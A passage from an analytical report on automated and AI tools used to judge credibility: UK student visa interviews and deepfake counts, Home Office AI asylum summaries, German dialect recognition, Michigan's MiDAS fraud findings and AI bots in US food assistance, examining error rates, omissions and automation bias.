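An applicant who ignores the invitation cannot proceed. In Times Higher Education's *‘No humans, no hassle’ but does AI for overseas admissions work?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz said of AI in admissions generally that if people must accept the data collection or give up on applying, "that's not much of a choice".

It is unclear how much of the assessment the software does. Essex mentions no automated score, but it describes the assessment by staff as "final", so Enroly's employees or software may have made an earlier one. Enroly is not known to have published what its software measures, how often it is wrong, or whether reviewers see a result before they watch the video. Seeing the result first could encourage automation bias. Acumen, a competitor, advertises AI-powered credibility interviews with automated "quality scoring", which could cover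 anything from the sound of the recording to the persuasiveness of the answers.

Abertay University's *CAS Shield credibility check list* warns that unsuccessful students will hear the result "but not necessarily why". The second recording at Essex is a safeguard, but the university decides who gets one and does not promise to tell applicants which answer caused the doubt, so someone who misunderstood a question the first time could easily misunderstand it again.

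A rejected applicant might also find it hard to have the recording reviewed later. The Home Office requires universities to keep records of interviews that led to an offer, but this rule is about students they sponsor, so it does not appear to cover applicants they rejected.

### Enroly's count of deepfakes

Enroly has released figures on cheating for one intake, January 2025. The PIE News' *Deepfaking emerges as “growing reality” in student interviews* (2025) reports that about 20,000 interviews took place and that 1.3% involved "outright deception", according to Phoebe O'Donnell, the company's head of services. The numbers of interviews below follow from her percentages:

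| Type of deception | Share of interviews | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Lip-syncing | 0.6% | 120 |
| Deepfake attempts | 0.15% | 30 |
| Third-party support | 0.1% | 20 |
| Not itemised | 0.45% | 90 |
| Total | 1.3% | 260 |

The published reports do not define these categories. Lip-syncing presumably means the applicant mouthed the words while someone else spoke, and third-party support presumably means a helper supplied answers. A deepfake is manipulated video or sound that imitates a person, and O'Donnell described fake faces laid over real ones. She also mentioned impersonation, which may account for some of the unlabelled cases.

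These figures come from Enroly, which sells protection against the fraud it counts and has not explained how it confirmed a case. The 260 may include honest applicants, and they exclude anyone who cheated undetected. O'Donnell herself called deepfakes "incredibly hard to detect" in the longer version of the article, *Deepfaking emerges as “small but growing” trend in student interviews*, carried by BUILA, an association of university international offices. According to that version, Enroly had flagged no deepfakes in the September 2025 intake, presumably a slip for 2024, since the article dates from February 2025. The rise from none to about 30 could reflect more attempts or better detection. No later figures from Enroly are known.

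Deepfakes were so rare that even a good detector would mostly flag genuine applicants. A detector that caught all 30 deepfakes but wrongly flagged 1% of the other 19,970 interviews would flag about 200 genuine applicants, and only 13% of its flags would be right. These mistakes would do little harm if each flag led to a short live call, but a great deal if it led to a rejection.

### Who is speaking, and whether they mean it

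If staff suspect that the person on the screen is not the applicant, they can compare the face with the passport or arrange a live call. They can also compare the recording with the student who turns up to enrol, whose passport the university has to copy anyway. The same checks can clear an applicant who was wrongly suspected.

Whether an applicant sincerely wants to study is much harder to establish, because no record shows what a person intends. Staff can check related facts, such as the applicant's bank balance and earlier qualifications, and test what the applicant knows about the course. But someone who can list every module may still plan to spend the year working. Applicants who simply want the degree may also do badly on such a test. Motives can be mixed too, and applicants have to describe the career their degree will lead to without giving the impression that they are coming to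 Britain for a job.

An applicant's later conduct does not settle whether they were sincere at the interview. A student who drops out may have been sincere, and nobody finds out what rejected applicants would have done. A university therefore cannot calculate how often it wrongly rejects people as insincere, however many interviews it holds.

Universities and vendors tend to treat suspected impersonation or outside help as the same problem as unconvincing answers. Essex concludes that an applicant is "not a genuine or credible student" if another person appears to be helping or has taken the applicant's place, and it describes applicants with unconvincing answers in similar terms. The vendor Shortlister sells recorded interviews that both verify identity and "evaluate motivation".

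Deception and a failed credibility interview can have very different consequences. A Home Office spokesperson told The PIE News that people who use deception may face a ten-year ban on applying for UK visas. The University of Bristol's *Credibility interviews, document verification and refusals* lists false information and a failed credibility interview as separate reasons for refusal. A university that records a vague answer about career plans as "deception" confuses the two. Other universities could also learn of the label, since the Home Office urges universities to share intelligence about abuse.

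### Rehearsed answers, weak English and bad connections

Essex tells applicants to prepare thoroughly for the later interview with UKVI, but not to memorise a script or sound rehearsed. Bristol publishes likely questions and links to a video of a well-prepared student. Honest applicants are likely to practise, especially those speaking a second language with a university place at stake. A polished answer may therefore come from an agent's script or from a nervous student's repeated practice. A follow-up question can help to distinguish the two, because a student who understands the answer can usually rephrase it. A fixed list of recorded questions gives less opportunity to follow up.

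Weak English can also be mistaken for dishonesty. Birkbeck's *Credibility interviews* says the college uses its CAS Shield interview to assess both applicants' English and whether they are genuine students. An applicant who answers with little detail may not have understood the question. Universities are entitled to require good English, but if staff recorded the two findings separately, such an applicant could take a language course and apply again instead of being left under suspicion.

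Technical trouble can resemble cheating. On a slow connection the sound may run ahead of the picture, which a reviewer could mistake for lip-syncing. Edinburgh Napier University's *Credibility interviews* asks for a good connection and a quiet room, and warns that applicants may have to record again if there is background noise. It also requires applicants to look directly at the camera throughout, and says that looking away may raise concerns about credibility and lead to a fail. Some people who look away are reading from notes, but others are thinking, or looking at the screen instead of the lens. The lie detection experiments described earlier give no reason to think that a human or automated reviewer can tell the difference from the eyes alone.

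### The Home Office's own interviews

UKVI may still call an applicant who has passed the university's interview to its own credibility interview during the visa application. According to the University of Bristol, UKVI staff normally conduct these interviews over a video link. Essex advises applicants to ask if a question is unclear, which would help little in a recorded interview. Some universities also use live interviewers. Coventry University's *Credibility Interviews* tells applicants to alert the interviewer if something goes wrong with the call, and says they may get a new appointment if they have trouble joining.

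A live interviewer can clear up a misheard question but has no better access to the applicant's intentions. Kennedy (2026), in *UKVI rejects 80% of students called to interview as visa refusals surge*, reports that UKVI rejected 79% of the prospective students it called to interview in a six-month period. UKVI may mostly call people it already doubts, and the figure may include some who never attended, so it does not show that 79% were insincere. Dickinson quotes a Nigerian agent who tells applicants not to go if invited, presumably because their university would withdraw its sponsorship anyway.

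Jamie Arrowsmith of Universities UK, which represents universities, told the Financial Times that many refusals appear to rest on "flawed, inconsistent and highly subjective reasoning". His members have an interest in fewer refusals, but outsiders could test his complaint by comparing interview records with the reasons UKVI gave. In November 2026 universities asked for a formal inspection of the Home Office over the rise in refusals, according to PoliticsHome's *Universities Ask Watchdog To Investigate Home Office Over Student Visa Refusals* (2026).

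## AI summaries and dialect recognition in asylum interviews

Human officers also interview asylum applicants in Britain, but since April 2026 an AI tool called Asylum Case Summarisation has condensed the transcripts for caseworkers before they decide claims. The German asylum authorities use a program that estimates where applicants come from based on how they speak. Both tools can make an honest account look inconsistent, although neither is a lie detector, and a summary can also hide a real inconsistency.

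### From the applicant's words to the summary

Applicants who do not speak English answer through an interpreter, and the written transcript of their answers can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer from before the rollout, the ministry did not use AI to transcribe the interviews. The ministry has said publicly only that the summaries come from "a Large Language Model". The campaign group Open Rights Group investigated the tool for six months and identifies the model as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

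If the interpreter chose a wrong word or someone mistyped a date, the mistake is already in the text that the model receives, and the summary can add another. Suppose an account contains 40 important facts, and the interpreter, the transcript and the summary each preserve 99% of the facts that reach them. About 97% survive all three steps, so on average slightly more than one of the 40 is missing or altered, and a single wrong date can make an account look inconsistent.

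Mistakes in the transcript are easier to catch than mistakes in the summary. Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth points out that they never see the summary. Only the caseworker can compare the two.

Some explanations never reach the transcript because the applicant has no time to give them, and a summary cannot restore them. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports what Britain's borders inspectorate found in the second half of 2025, before the rollout. Inspectors read case files in which officers had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not properly explored important facts. More than 80% of the caseworkers who answered a survey thought interviews were too short. The inspectors describe a two-hour limit with an optional extra half hour, but the Home Office disputes this and says it has allowed at least two and a half hours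 since November 2024.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used AI summaries in the first trial and 45 in the second, while 15 others in each trial worked without them. They logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without. Caseworkers recorded their own times, and those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. This was a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the summaries and 49 minutes with them.

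The evaluation also compared a sample of decisions from both groups and found them of similar quality. However, specialists had read every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore gives no evidence of how bad summaries affect decisions, and in regular use nearly all summaries reach caseworkers without that check.

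Even with the worst summaries removed, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the information. This was probably six people, since the survey after the first trial had 26 replies. The Home Office left out the survey after the second trial, which had only six replies. In the first survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

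Some caseworkers also said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. The evaluation recommended dealing with the tool's limitations before a full rollout, but it is unclear whether the current version has references. References would help considerably with suspected inconsistencies, since a caseworker who doubted a date could go straight to the applicant's own words.

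Outsiders cannot examine the pilot in much more detail. In a June 2026 decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, the information regulator (ICO) let the ministry withhold further material about how it had evaluated its asylum tools. One ground was that the material concerned policy still in development, although the summarisation tool had been in use since April.

### The 203 summaries checked since the rollout

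Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 (68%) and failed 45 (22%). The ministry has not publicly explained what happened to the other 19. Under the procedure Illingworth describes, a summary goes to a second review if it fails the first or if a reviewer flags it, so the 19 were probably flagged summaries that had neither passed nor failed.

The numbers for the second review only partly fit this. If all 45 failures and all 19 others had gone forward, there would have been 64 second reviews, but the report counts 56. Perhaps the other eight were still waiting. Of the 56, 30 failed.

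*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from the British immigration law information service EIN, quotes the campaigners' conclusion that 22% of the sample failed the first stage and 15% failed the second, both well above the pilot's 9%. The 15% is 30 out of 203, and would rise to 19% if the eight missing summaries also failed.

The lower figure is safer to use, since 26 of the 56 summaries did not fail on a second check. If the specialists picked the 203 at random, the true failure rate at the second stage is probably between 11% and 20%. That suggests a worse result than in the pilot but does not prove it, because the pilot's 9% is also uncertain and the two exercises used different standards. These rates do not apply to AI summaries in general, since a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

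Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is based on an estimate of about 70,000 summaries in four months, which is four times the average of 17,515 cases the Home Office handles each month. The estimate is probably too high. Tuckett reports that the whole backlog of undecided claims had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, so the monthly figures may well count the same case more than once. If there were 20,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked about 1%.

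Checking 203 summaries is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, because the estimate's accuracy depends more on the number checked than on the share. But the share matters a great deal for protecting applicants. At a failure rate of 15%, 20,000 summaries would include about 3,000 bad ones, and the specialists would have seen about 30 of them. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, but Illingworth found that it had received only seven reports in four months, so caseworkers were either missing most of the errors or not reporting them.

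### How a missing explanation can pass the check

The specialists score each summary on five criteria, but only two can make it fail. One is whether the summary is useful for orientation in the case. The other is consistency with the facts in the transcript, where a score of 2 or below is a fail. A summary does not fail for a low score on relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts from the interview.

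A serious omission could still cause a failure if the specialist decided that it made the summary useless for orientation. But a summary can give a good overview of a case and lack the one sentence that resolves a contradiction. The pilot was stricter about omissions, since missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The live failure rate may therefore understate how often important facts are left out.

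An invented case shows how this could affect an applicant. An Afghan man tells the friend filling in his form that the Taliban detained him in "the second month" of the year. The Afghan year begins in March, so he means late April 2022, but the friend writes "February 2022". At the interview, the man says that he was detained in late April, about two weeks after his brother's funeral. When the officer asks why the form has February, the man explains the calendar and his friend's mistake. His explanation appears on page 31 of the transcript.

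The tool produces the sentence, "The claimant was detained for nine days in late April 2022, after his brother's funeral." This is correct but omits the explanation about the calendar.

Some weeks later, a caseworker preparing the decision compares the summary with the form and finds that the dates conflict. The February date also falls before the funeral, so the man seems to have changed the order of events as well, and a single slip by his friend now looks like two contradictions. A specialist checking this summary would probably pass it, because it agrees with the transcript and gives a fair overview of the case.

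The caseworker can still find the explanation by reading page 31. If she does not, the man may read in his refusal letter that he gave inconsistent dates, and his first chance to point to the transcript comes after the decision. He would not know that a summary had played a part. Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in another parliamentary answer, *Asylum* (2026), that the Home Office gives claimants no details of the tools it uses. According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and reported by EIN, parts of this practice are likely to be unlawful, particularly the failure to tell applicants.

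A summary can also conceal a real conflict. If an applicant gave February on page 12 and April on page 31 without explanation, a summary containing only the April date would hide the discrepancy. This could help someone who was lying. It could also harm an honest applicant, because the caseworker would see no reason to ask about the dates, and the conflict might first come up at an appeal, when the applicant remembered the events less clearly.

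### Whether caseworkers still read everything

The government answers these concerns by saying that the summary does not replace the transcript. Norris wrote in *Asylum* (2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim. If they did so attentively, the caseworker in the example would find page 31 and the omission would do no harm.

Ministers also say that the tool saves 23 minutes per case, and Illingworth argues that the two claims are in tension. The pilot measured the saving in time spent reviewing the transcript. In his view, caseworkers save that time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

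Caseworkers could also have saved time while still reading all the evidence. The Home Office describes the tool as a way for caseworkers to familiarise themselves with a case or return to it, and users in the pilot called the summary a refresher. A caseworker might read the whole transcript once, put the case aside, and later use the summary instead of rereading the transcript. People may also read faster when they already know the outline of a story.

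The pilot's published results do not show which explanation is right, because they do not separate first readings from later ones. Even the more favourable explanation leaves a problem, because caseworkers return to a transcript when they are comparing answers and writing the decision, and that is when they need the applicant's explanation of a conflicting date. A caseworker who read page 31 three weeks earlier may have forgotten it.

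None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the second trial thought the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of such influence, and automation bias can affect even those who believe they are checking carefully. Researchers could easily test for it directly by giving two groups of caseworkers the same transcripts, one with complete summaries and the other with summaries that leave out one important explanation, and comparing how many in each group record a contradiction.

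Working conditions make the assurance harder to rely on. Tuckett's inspectors found that 84% of the caseworkers they surveyed thought senior managers put quantity before quality. Managers had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. Caseworkers also typically left the role after about 11 months. Someone who takes over a case has no memory of the interview and may depend more on the summary.

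The Home Office points to its regular quality checks, which cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents but not the summary itself. The checks can show that a caseworker opened or cited the transcript, but are unlikely to show that she noticed a particular answer in it. They were also weak in general. In the year to October 2025, senior caseworkers re-examined specialists' assessments of decisions and found only 38% of those assessments satisfactory.

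It is doubtful that the tool has made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the average number of initial decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures do not show that the summaries caused delays, because the backlog had shrunk, leaving fewer claims to decide, and staffing or policy may also have changed. But a saving of 23 minutes would be too small to detect in the overall figures anyway, since the wait is usually far longer.

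### Conflicts with country information

A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, can produce a different kind of inconsistency, between the applicant's account and what the Home Office believes about the applicant's country. Caseworkers type in questions, and the tool finds and summarises the Home Office's country policy notes. In its late 2024 pilot, users saved an average of 37 minutes of research per case and reported that 82% of their queries produced sufficient information and references.

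This tool has an advantage over the other because it refers caseworkers to its sources, and they are supposed to open the full note. Its weakness is that the notes can be out of date and lack detail. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the notes are already summaries, so the tool summarises summaries, and that the Home Office is slow to update them.

Suppose an applicant says that a militia controlled her town in June, and the latest note, written in March, describes the town as under government control. Both can be true, and a careful caseworker would check the note's date, but a summary that omitted the date would make the applicant seem to have invented the militia. A note about a whole province can mislead in the same way if her town was an exception. Reading the full note would reveal the omitted date, but not what happened after March.

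The published accounts of how the Home Office monitors the two tools conflict. Norris told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that specialists were still testing the search tool and that the summarisation tool was operational. In another answer the same day, also titled *Asylum* (2026), he said the summarisation tool was not yet operational. EIN reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing of the search tool had stopped. Caseworkers can still report its mistakes, but nobody routinely checks for them.

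### How German dialect recognition works

The German program deals with where an applicant without documents comes from, a narrower question than the British tools address. The answer can decide a claim, because the authorities assess the danger an applicant would face in a particular country. Officials traditionally ask about the applicant's village, local customs and political institutions, and compare the answers with what they know about the country.

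*When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026), drawing on research by Leix Palumbo, explains that Germany was the first European country to add voice recognition to the asylum process. The authorities presented it as a way to process rising numbers of applications faster. The applicant describes a picture in their native language over a special telephone. The software compares the recording with stored voice samples and gives the applicant's likely origin in percentages.

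Dialect recognition has a much sounder basis than voice stress analysis, because people from different regions speak differently and a listener who knows a language well can often hear the difference. The test can also help honest applicants. A matching result supports the account of someone who lost a passport on the journey and has little other evidence of where they come from.

Dialects do not follow borders, which makes a mismatch harder to interpret. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, so even identifying the dialect perfectly would not establish which of these countries an applicant came from. Nationality also depends on law and family, so it may not match a person's accent, which depends largely on where and with whom they grew up. An Afghan citizen raised in Iran may sound Iranian, so the software could identify the accent correctly even though the applicant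 had told the truth about their nationality.

The picture test may add difficulties. Some people speak more formally to officials than they do at home, and an Arabic speaker who shifts towards the standard language drops some of the features that mark their dialect. Others have changed how they speak after years in another region.

The result also depends on which recordings the software has for comparison. Vallorani reports that the German authorities have disclosed the source of only one of their databases, the one for Levantine Arabic, which was bought from the University of Pennsylvania. She adds that linguists know little about how people speak in some regions affected by conflict, and that usage there can change quickly, as in Afghanistan. Members of minorities and speakers from remote areas are most at risk of a wrong result. If the database has no samples of an applicant's dialect,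 the software can at best find the closest dialect it has, unless it can report that none matches.

Suppose a man says he is Syrian and correctly describes his home town, but the software gives 60% for Egyptian Arabic and 30% for Levantine. An official would be wrong to conclude that there is a 60% chance he is Egyptian. The software compared his voice with its recordings, but did not take into account his description of the town or how many Egyptians falsely claim to be Syrian.

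### What an error rate of 15% means for an applicant

The German authorities have acknowledged a 15% margin of error, according to Vallorani. The simplest reading is that the software gets the origin wrong for 15 speakers in 100. The table applies that reading to 1,000 hypothetical applicants, and assumes that the software contradicts 15% of true claims about origin and 85% of false ones:

| False claims among 1,000 applicants | False claims contradicted | True claims contradicted | Share of mismatches that are false claims |
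|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 147 | 10% |
| 100 | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 300 | 255 | 105 | 71% |

The assumption about false claims may be too pessimistic. The software misses a false claim only if it mistakenly places the speaker in the country they falsely named, whereas any mistake can contradict a true claim. But even if the software contradicted every false claim, only 43% of the mismatches in the middle row would come from false claims.

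An average of 15% could also hide large differences between groups. If 80% of applicants spoke well-recorded dialects with an error rate of 10%, and the other 20% spoke poorly recorded ones with an error rate of 35%, the average would be 15%. Caseworkers need the error rate for the applicant's own language or dialect, because if they relied on the average, they would trust a mismatch far too much in the second group, which would include many of the minorities and people from remote areas whom Vallorani worries about.

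Repeating the test is a poor way to confirm a mismatch. If the software lacks samples from a speaker's valley, it is likely to misplace the speaker both times, and the speaker's brother too. The brothers' matching results would not be independent evidence, because the same gap in the database could explain both.

Independent evidence has to come from elsewhere. The applicant can say where they grew up, which languages the family spoke and how long they lived abroad, and an official can check this against their own knowledge of the place. A linguist who knows the region can listen to the recording and identify sounds or words that suggest a particular origin. The applicant could then respond to those specific findings, for example by explaining that they learned a word from a grandmother born across the border.

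## Virtual agents and fraud flags in American benefit programmes

In most of the systems described so far, software could raise a suspicion but a person made the decision. Michigan let software make the decision too. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) sent questionnaires to people who had claimed unemployment benefit, recorded many of them as fraudsters and started collecting money from them, often before any employee had looked at the case. The country's main food assistance programme has stricter rules about who may interview applicants and decide their cases, but states are now adding virtual agents and AI error checks to it.

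### How MiDAS treated silence

A case usually began with a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a claimant's statements. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper. If a claimant did not reply in time, the agency's decision rules, which it called logic trees, required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.

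Replying was not much safer, because some of the options led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. One question, quoted in the earlier opinion *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. The form had room for a written statement, but MiDAS had no way to determine what the claimant had intended. Unlike older versions of the form, the new one did not set out the facts behind the suspicion or warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

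Silence was especially weak evidence here because the people who went to court had all stopped receiving the benefits in question before the agency accused them. Patti Jo Cahoo's payments ended in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted the questionnaire to an online account that she had little reason to check. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which was careless but hardly showed that she had lied about leaving her job.

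Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to her old address. She later conceded that she had misreported her wages, but said it was a mistake. By then the state had taken $5,983.71 from her pay and tax refunds.

The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree and encouraged automation bias. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants.

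### What the state found when it checked

The best-known figure comes from an early stage of the state's review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that 93% of the findings checked so far were wrong. The final results, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. The last column follows from the others:

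| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the reviewers were right, only about 15% of the people MiDAS accused on its own had committed fraud. But the agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid without intending to cheat. So MiDAS was better at finding incorrect payments than the reversal rate suggests, but it wrongly treated inconsistencies as proof of misrepresentation.

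In other cases, the employer's record and the claimant's answers were both correct, but the agency's averaging made them appear to conflict. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, truthfully reporting no wages. Averaging would assign her $500 for every week, so she would appear to have lied eight times.

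Income averaging accounted for 72% of the 6,872 reversals described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on cases that had involved staff. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. Some dishonest claimants probably benefited, so the reversal rates, which measure how many accusations the agency could not support, probably overstate how many claimants were honest.

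In another 15% of those reversals, about 1,000 cases, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. Talking to these claimants before accusing them might have prevented the accusations.

The agency reversed a smaller share of investigators' findings than of the computer's, but the share was still 44%. One likely reason it was so high is that staff applied the same logic trees as the software. An employee who has to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud will make the same mistake. The comparison cannot measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases referred to them may have differed from the start.

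The number of people wrongly accused is less certain than the number of cases. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) gives the agency's figure as about 40,000. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) gives 40,000 as the number of residents whose cases were under review. The finished review covered 49,910 people, some with several cases. It is therefore plausible that 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but the published totals do not confirm it.

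### What the courts decided

The agency settled a first federal lawsuit in early 2017, agreeing to send fraud findings by post as well as email, match wages to particular weeks and delay collection while an appeal was pending. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

A second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), concerned compensation. The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014 and took his tax refund the following June, although he had protested on time. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people in his position could sue the state for damages over the lack of a fair procedure. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement, and a judge gave final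 approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to be heard. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) puts their number at 3,000, which would make the average payment about $6,700 before any legal costs. It adds that more than 1,000 of those accused declared bankruptcy.

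Cahoo and three other claimants were less successful against the officials in charge. In 2019 a federal appeals court let their case proceed on the understanding that MiDAS had cut off benefits without warning. Later evidence showed that none of the four had lost current payments, and that the state had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took any money. The same court therefore ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that two supervisors were immune, because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. It did not decide whether the questionnaires were constitutional.

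### The food assistance interview

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, and the states take applications and decide who qualifies. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2023, updated June 2025) explains how states must do both.

States must interview every household before approving it, and normally at least once a year afterwards. Only "merit staff", public employees hired under civil service rules, may conduct the interview and decide whether the household is eligible. States may not refuse an application without offering an interview, even if the form suggests that the household does not qualify. According to the toolkit, the applicant may have left something out by accident, made a typing error or misunderstood a question because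 of limited English.

The worker should also use the interview to clear up inconsistencies. If a household's expenses exceed its income, for example, the worker should ask whether it has other help that the form does not mention, perhaps from a relative. The toolkit recommends open questions. "What is your current living situation?" is better than "Are you currently homeless?" because a person sleeping on a cousin's sofa could honestly answer yes or no to the second. MiDAS gave claimants a few options to choose from, and the AVATAR kiosk accepted only "yes" or "no".

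SNAP's rules are also more lenient towards applicants who do not respond. A household that misses its interview gets a notice and can ask for a new appointment. If it does not respond, the state denies the application on the 30th day. The state can deny it immediately if the household refuses to cooperate, but not if there is any doubt about whether the household refused or merely failed to do something. Missing an appointment does not give a household a fraud record, though the household still goes without benefits. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one in three applicants are denied because they do not get through the process, not because they are ineligible.

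### What the bots may do with a mismatch

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) revises federal rules that date from January 2024. States only have to notify the service about certain bots and virtual agents, most of which follow fixed rules or answer routine enquiries. They need advance approval for AI or any other advanced automation that the memo does not list. A state seeking approval must explain how it will limit bias, check the tool's accuracy over time and trace what the tool did in an individual case if someone appeals.

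Georgia uses a bot to prepare some benefit renewal applications. It enters the household's information, compares it with the state's existing records and flags mismatches for a worker, who reviews and decides the case. Many of these mismatches should be innocent, because renewals are meant to find out what has changed. If a woman's form lists a new employer and the state's file lists the old one, she most likely changed jobs. The memo does not explain whether the worker sees the bot's flag as a possible change, a possible error or a possible lie, and the label could well affect how the worker asks about the mismatch.

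Kentucky's virtual agent comes closer to an automated interviewer. Between full renewals, some households have to report whether their circumstances have changed. The agent asks the questions by phone, records the answers and a spoken signature, and processes the report if nothing has changed. If the report is incomplete or mentions a change, the agent creates a task for a worker. This escalation rule is sensible because it depends on what the caller reports, not how the caller sounds.

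The virtual agent is weakest when a caller mistakenly answers "no" to a question about changes. A caller who has forgotten a small pay rise, or does not think that extra shifts count as a change, completes the call without speaking to anyone. If a wage record later reveals the increase, the state has a signed recording of a false answer. A caseworker might have avoided the problem by asking whether anyone's hours had gone up.

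The Texas bot goes furthest in acting on what it finds. It compares the state's eligibility records with death records from the Bureau of Vital Statistics and the Social Security Administration. If it finds a "perfect match" for someone who lives alone, it updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action. The description does not mention a worker taking part.

There are good reasons to treat a reported death differently from a wage discrepancy. A death ends a one-person household's eligibility for benefits, so nobody has to estimate anything or judge anyone's honesty. In a larger household, someone would have to recalculate the survivors' benefits. Michigan's quarterly wage records could not show what a person had earned in a particular week, even if they belonged to the right person and contained the right total.

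The odds that a match is correct are probably better too. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 people living alone on SNAP die in a year, and the records wrongly list one living person in 10,000 as dead. The bot would send about 1,010 notices, of which about 1,000 would be correct. A match can be reliable when the event is fairly common and errors in the records are very rare.

That leaves ten living people about to lose their food benefits. If a clerk had entered a death under the wrong person's number, matching more details would not protect that person, because every detail would still match. A phone call probably would. An unanswered notice does not confirm the death, since a living person who has moved or is in hospital may not answer either. The match is strong enough to justify contacting the household at once. Whether it justifies stopping the benefits without a further check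 depends on how often the death records are wrong, and the memo gives no figure.

### Whether AI can hold the interview

No state appears to let AI conduct the SNAP eligibility interview. None of the tools in the federal memo does so, and the staffing rule requires merit staff to conduct the interview. The closest tools are virtual agents such as Kentucky's and a similar one in Arizona, which transcribes callers' spoken answers to a periodic report.

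The staffing rule may loosen. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), issued in May, invited states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit personnel do certification work. The memo does not mention AI, and "personnel" most naturally means contractors. A state that wanted software to conduct interviews would still face the separate rules on automation. The agency became the Food and Nutrition Administration on 1 June 2026. In January it had proposed collecting extra data from states on bots and non-merit staff, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarises regulations.

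New York's AI phone assistant, EVA, stays within permitted uses. Dutchess County (2026) reports that 17 of the state's counties have started using parts of it over the past two years. In Dutchess, one part answers general questions around the clock in more than 30 languages. It has no access to confidential information and makes no decisions. It handled nearly 1,200 calls between 1 July and early August, saving just over 23 hours of staff time, or a little more than a minute per call.

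The second part takes over after a worker finishes the interview. It reads out the client's rights and responsibilities in their preferred language, and the client confirms aloud that they understand them. More than 900 clients had used it by August. The county credits EVA with raising the share of applications processed within 30 days from 74% in July 2025 to 83% a year later, but other causes could also explain a difference between two months.

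If a client fails to report a new job, the recording of her spoken confirmation might serve as evidence in a later dispute that she knew she had to. But people often say they have understood something just to get to the end of a call. Asking her to explain in her own words what she must report would provide better evidence.

### Why states want fewer errors

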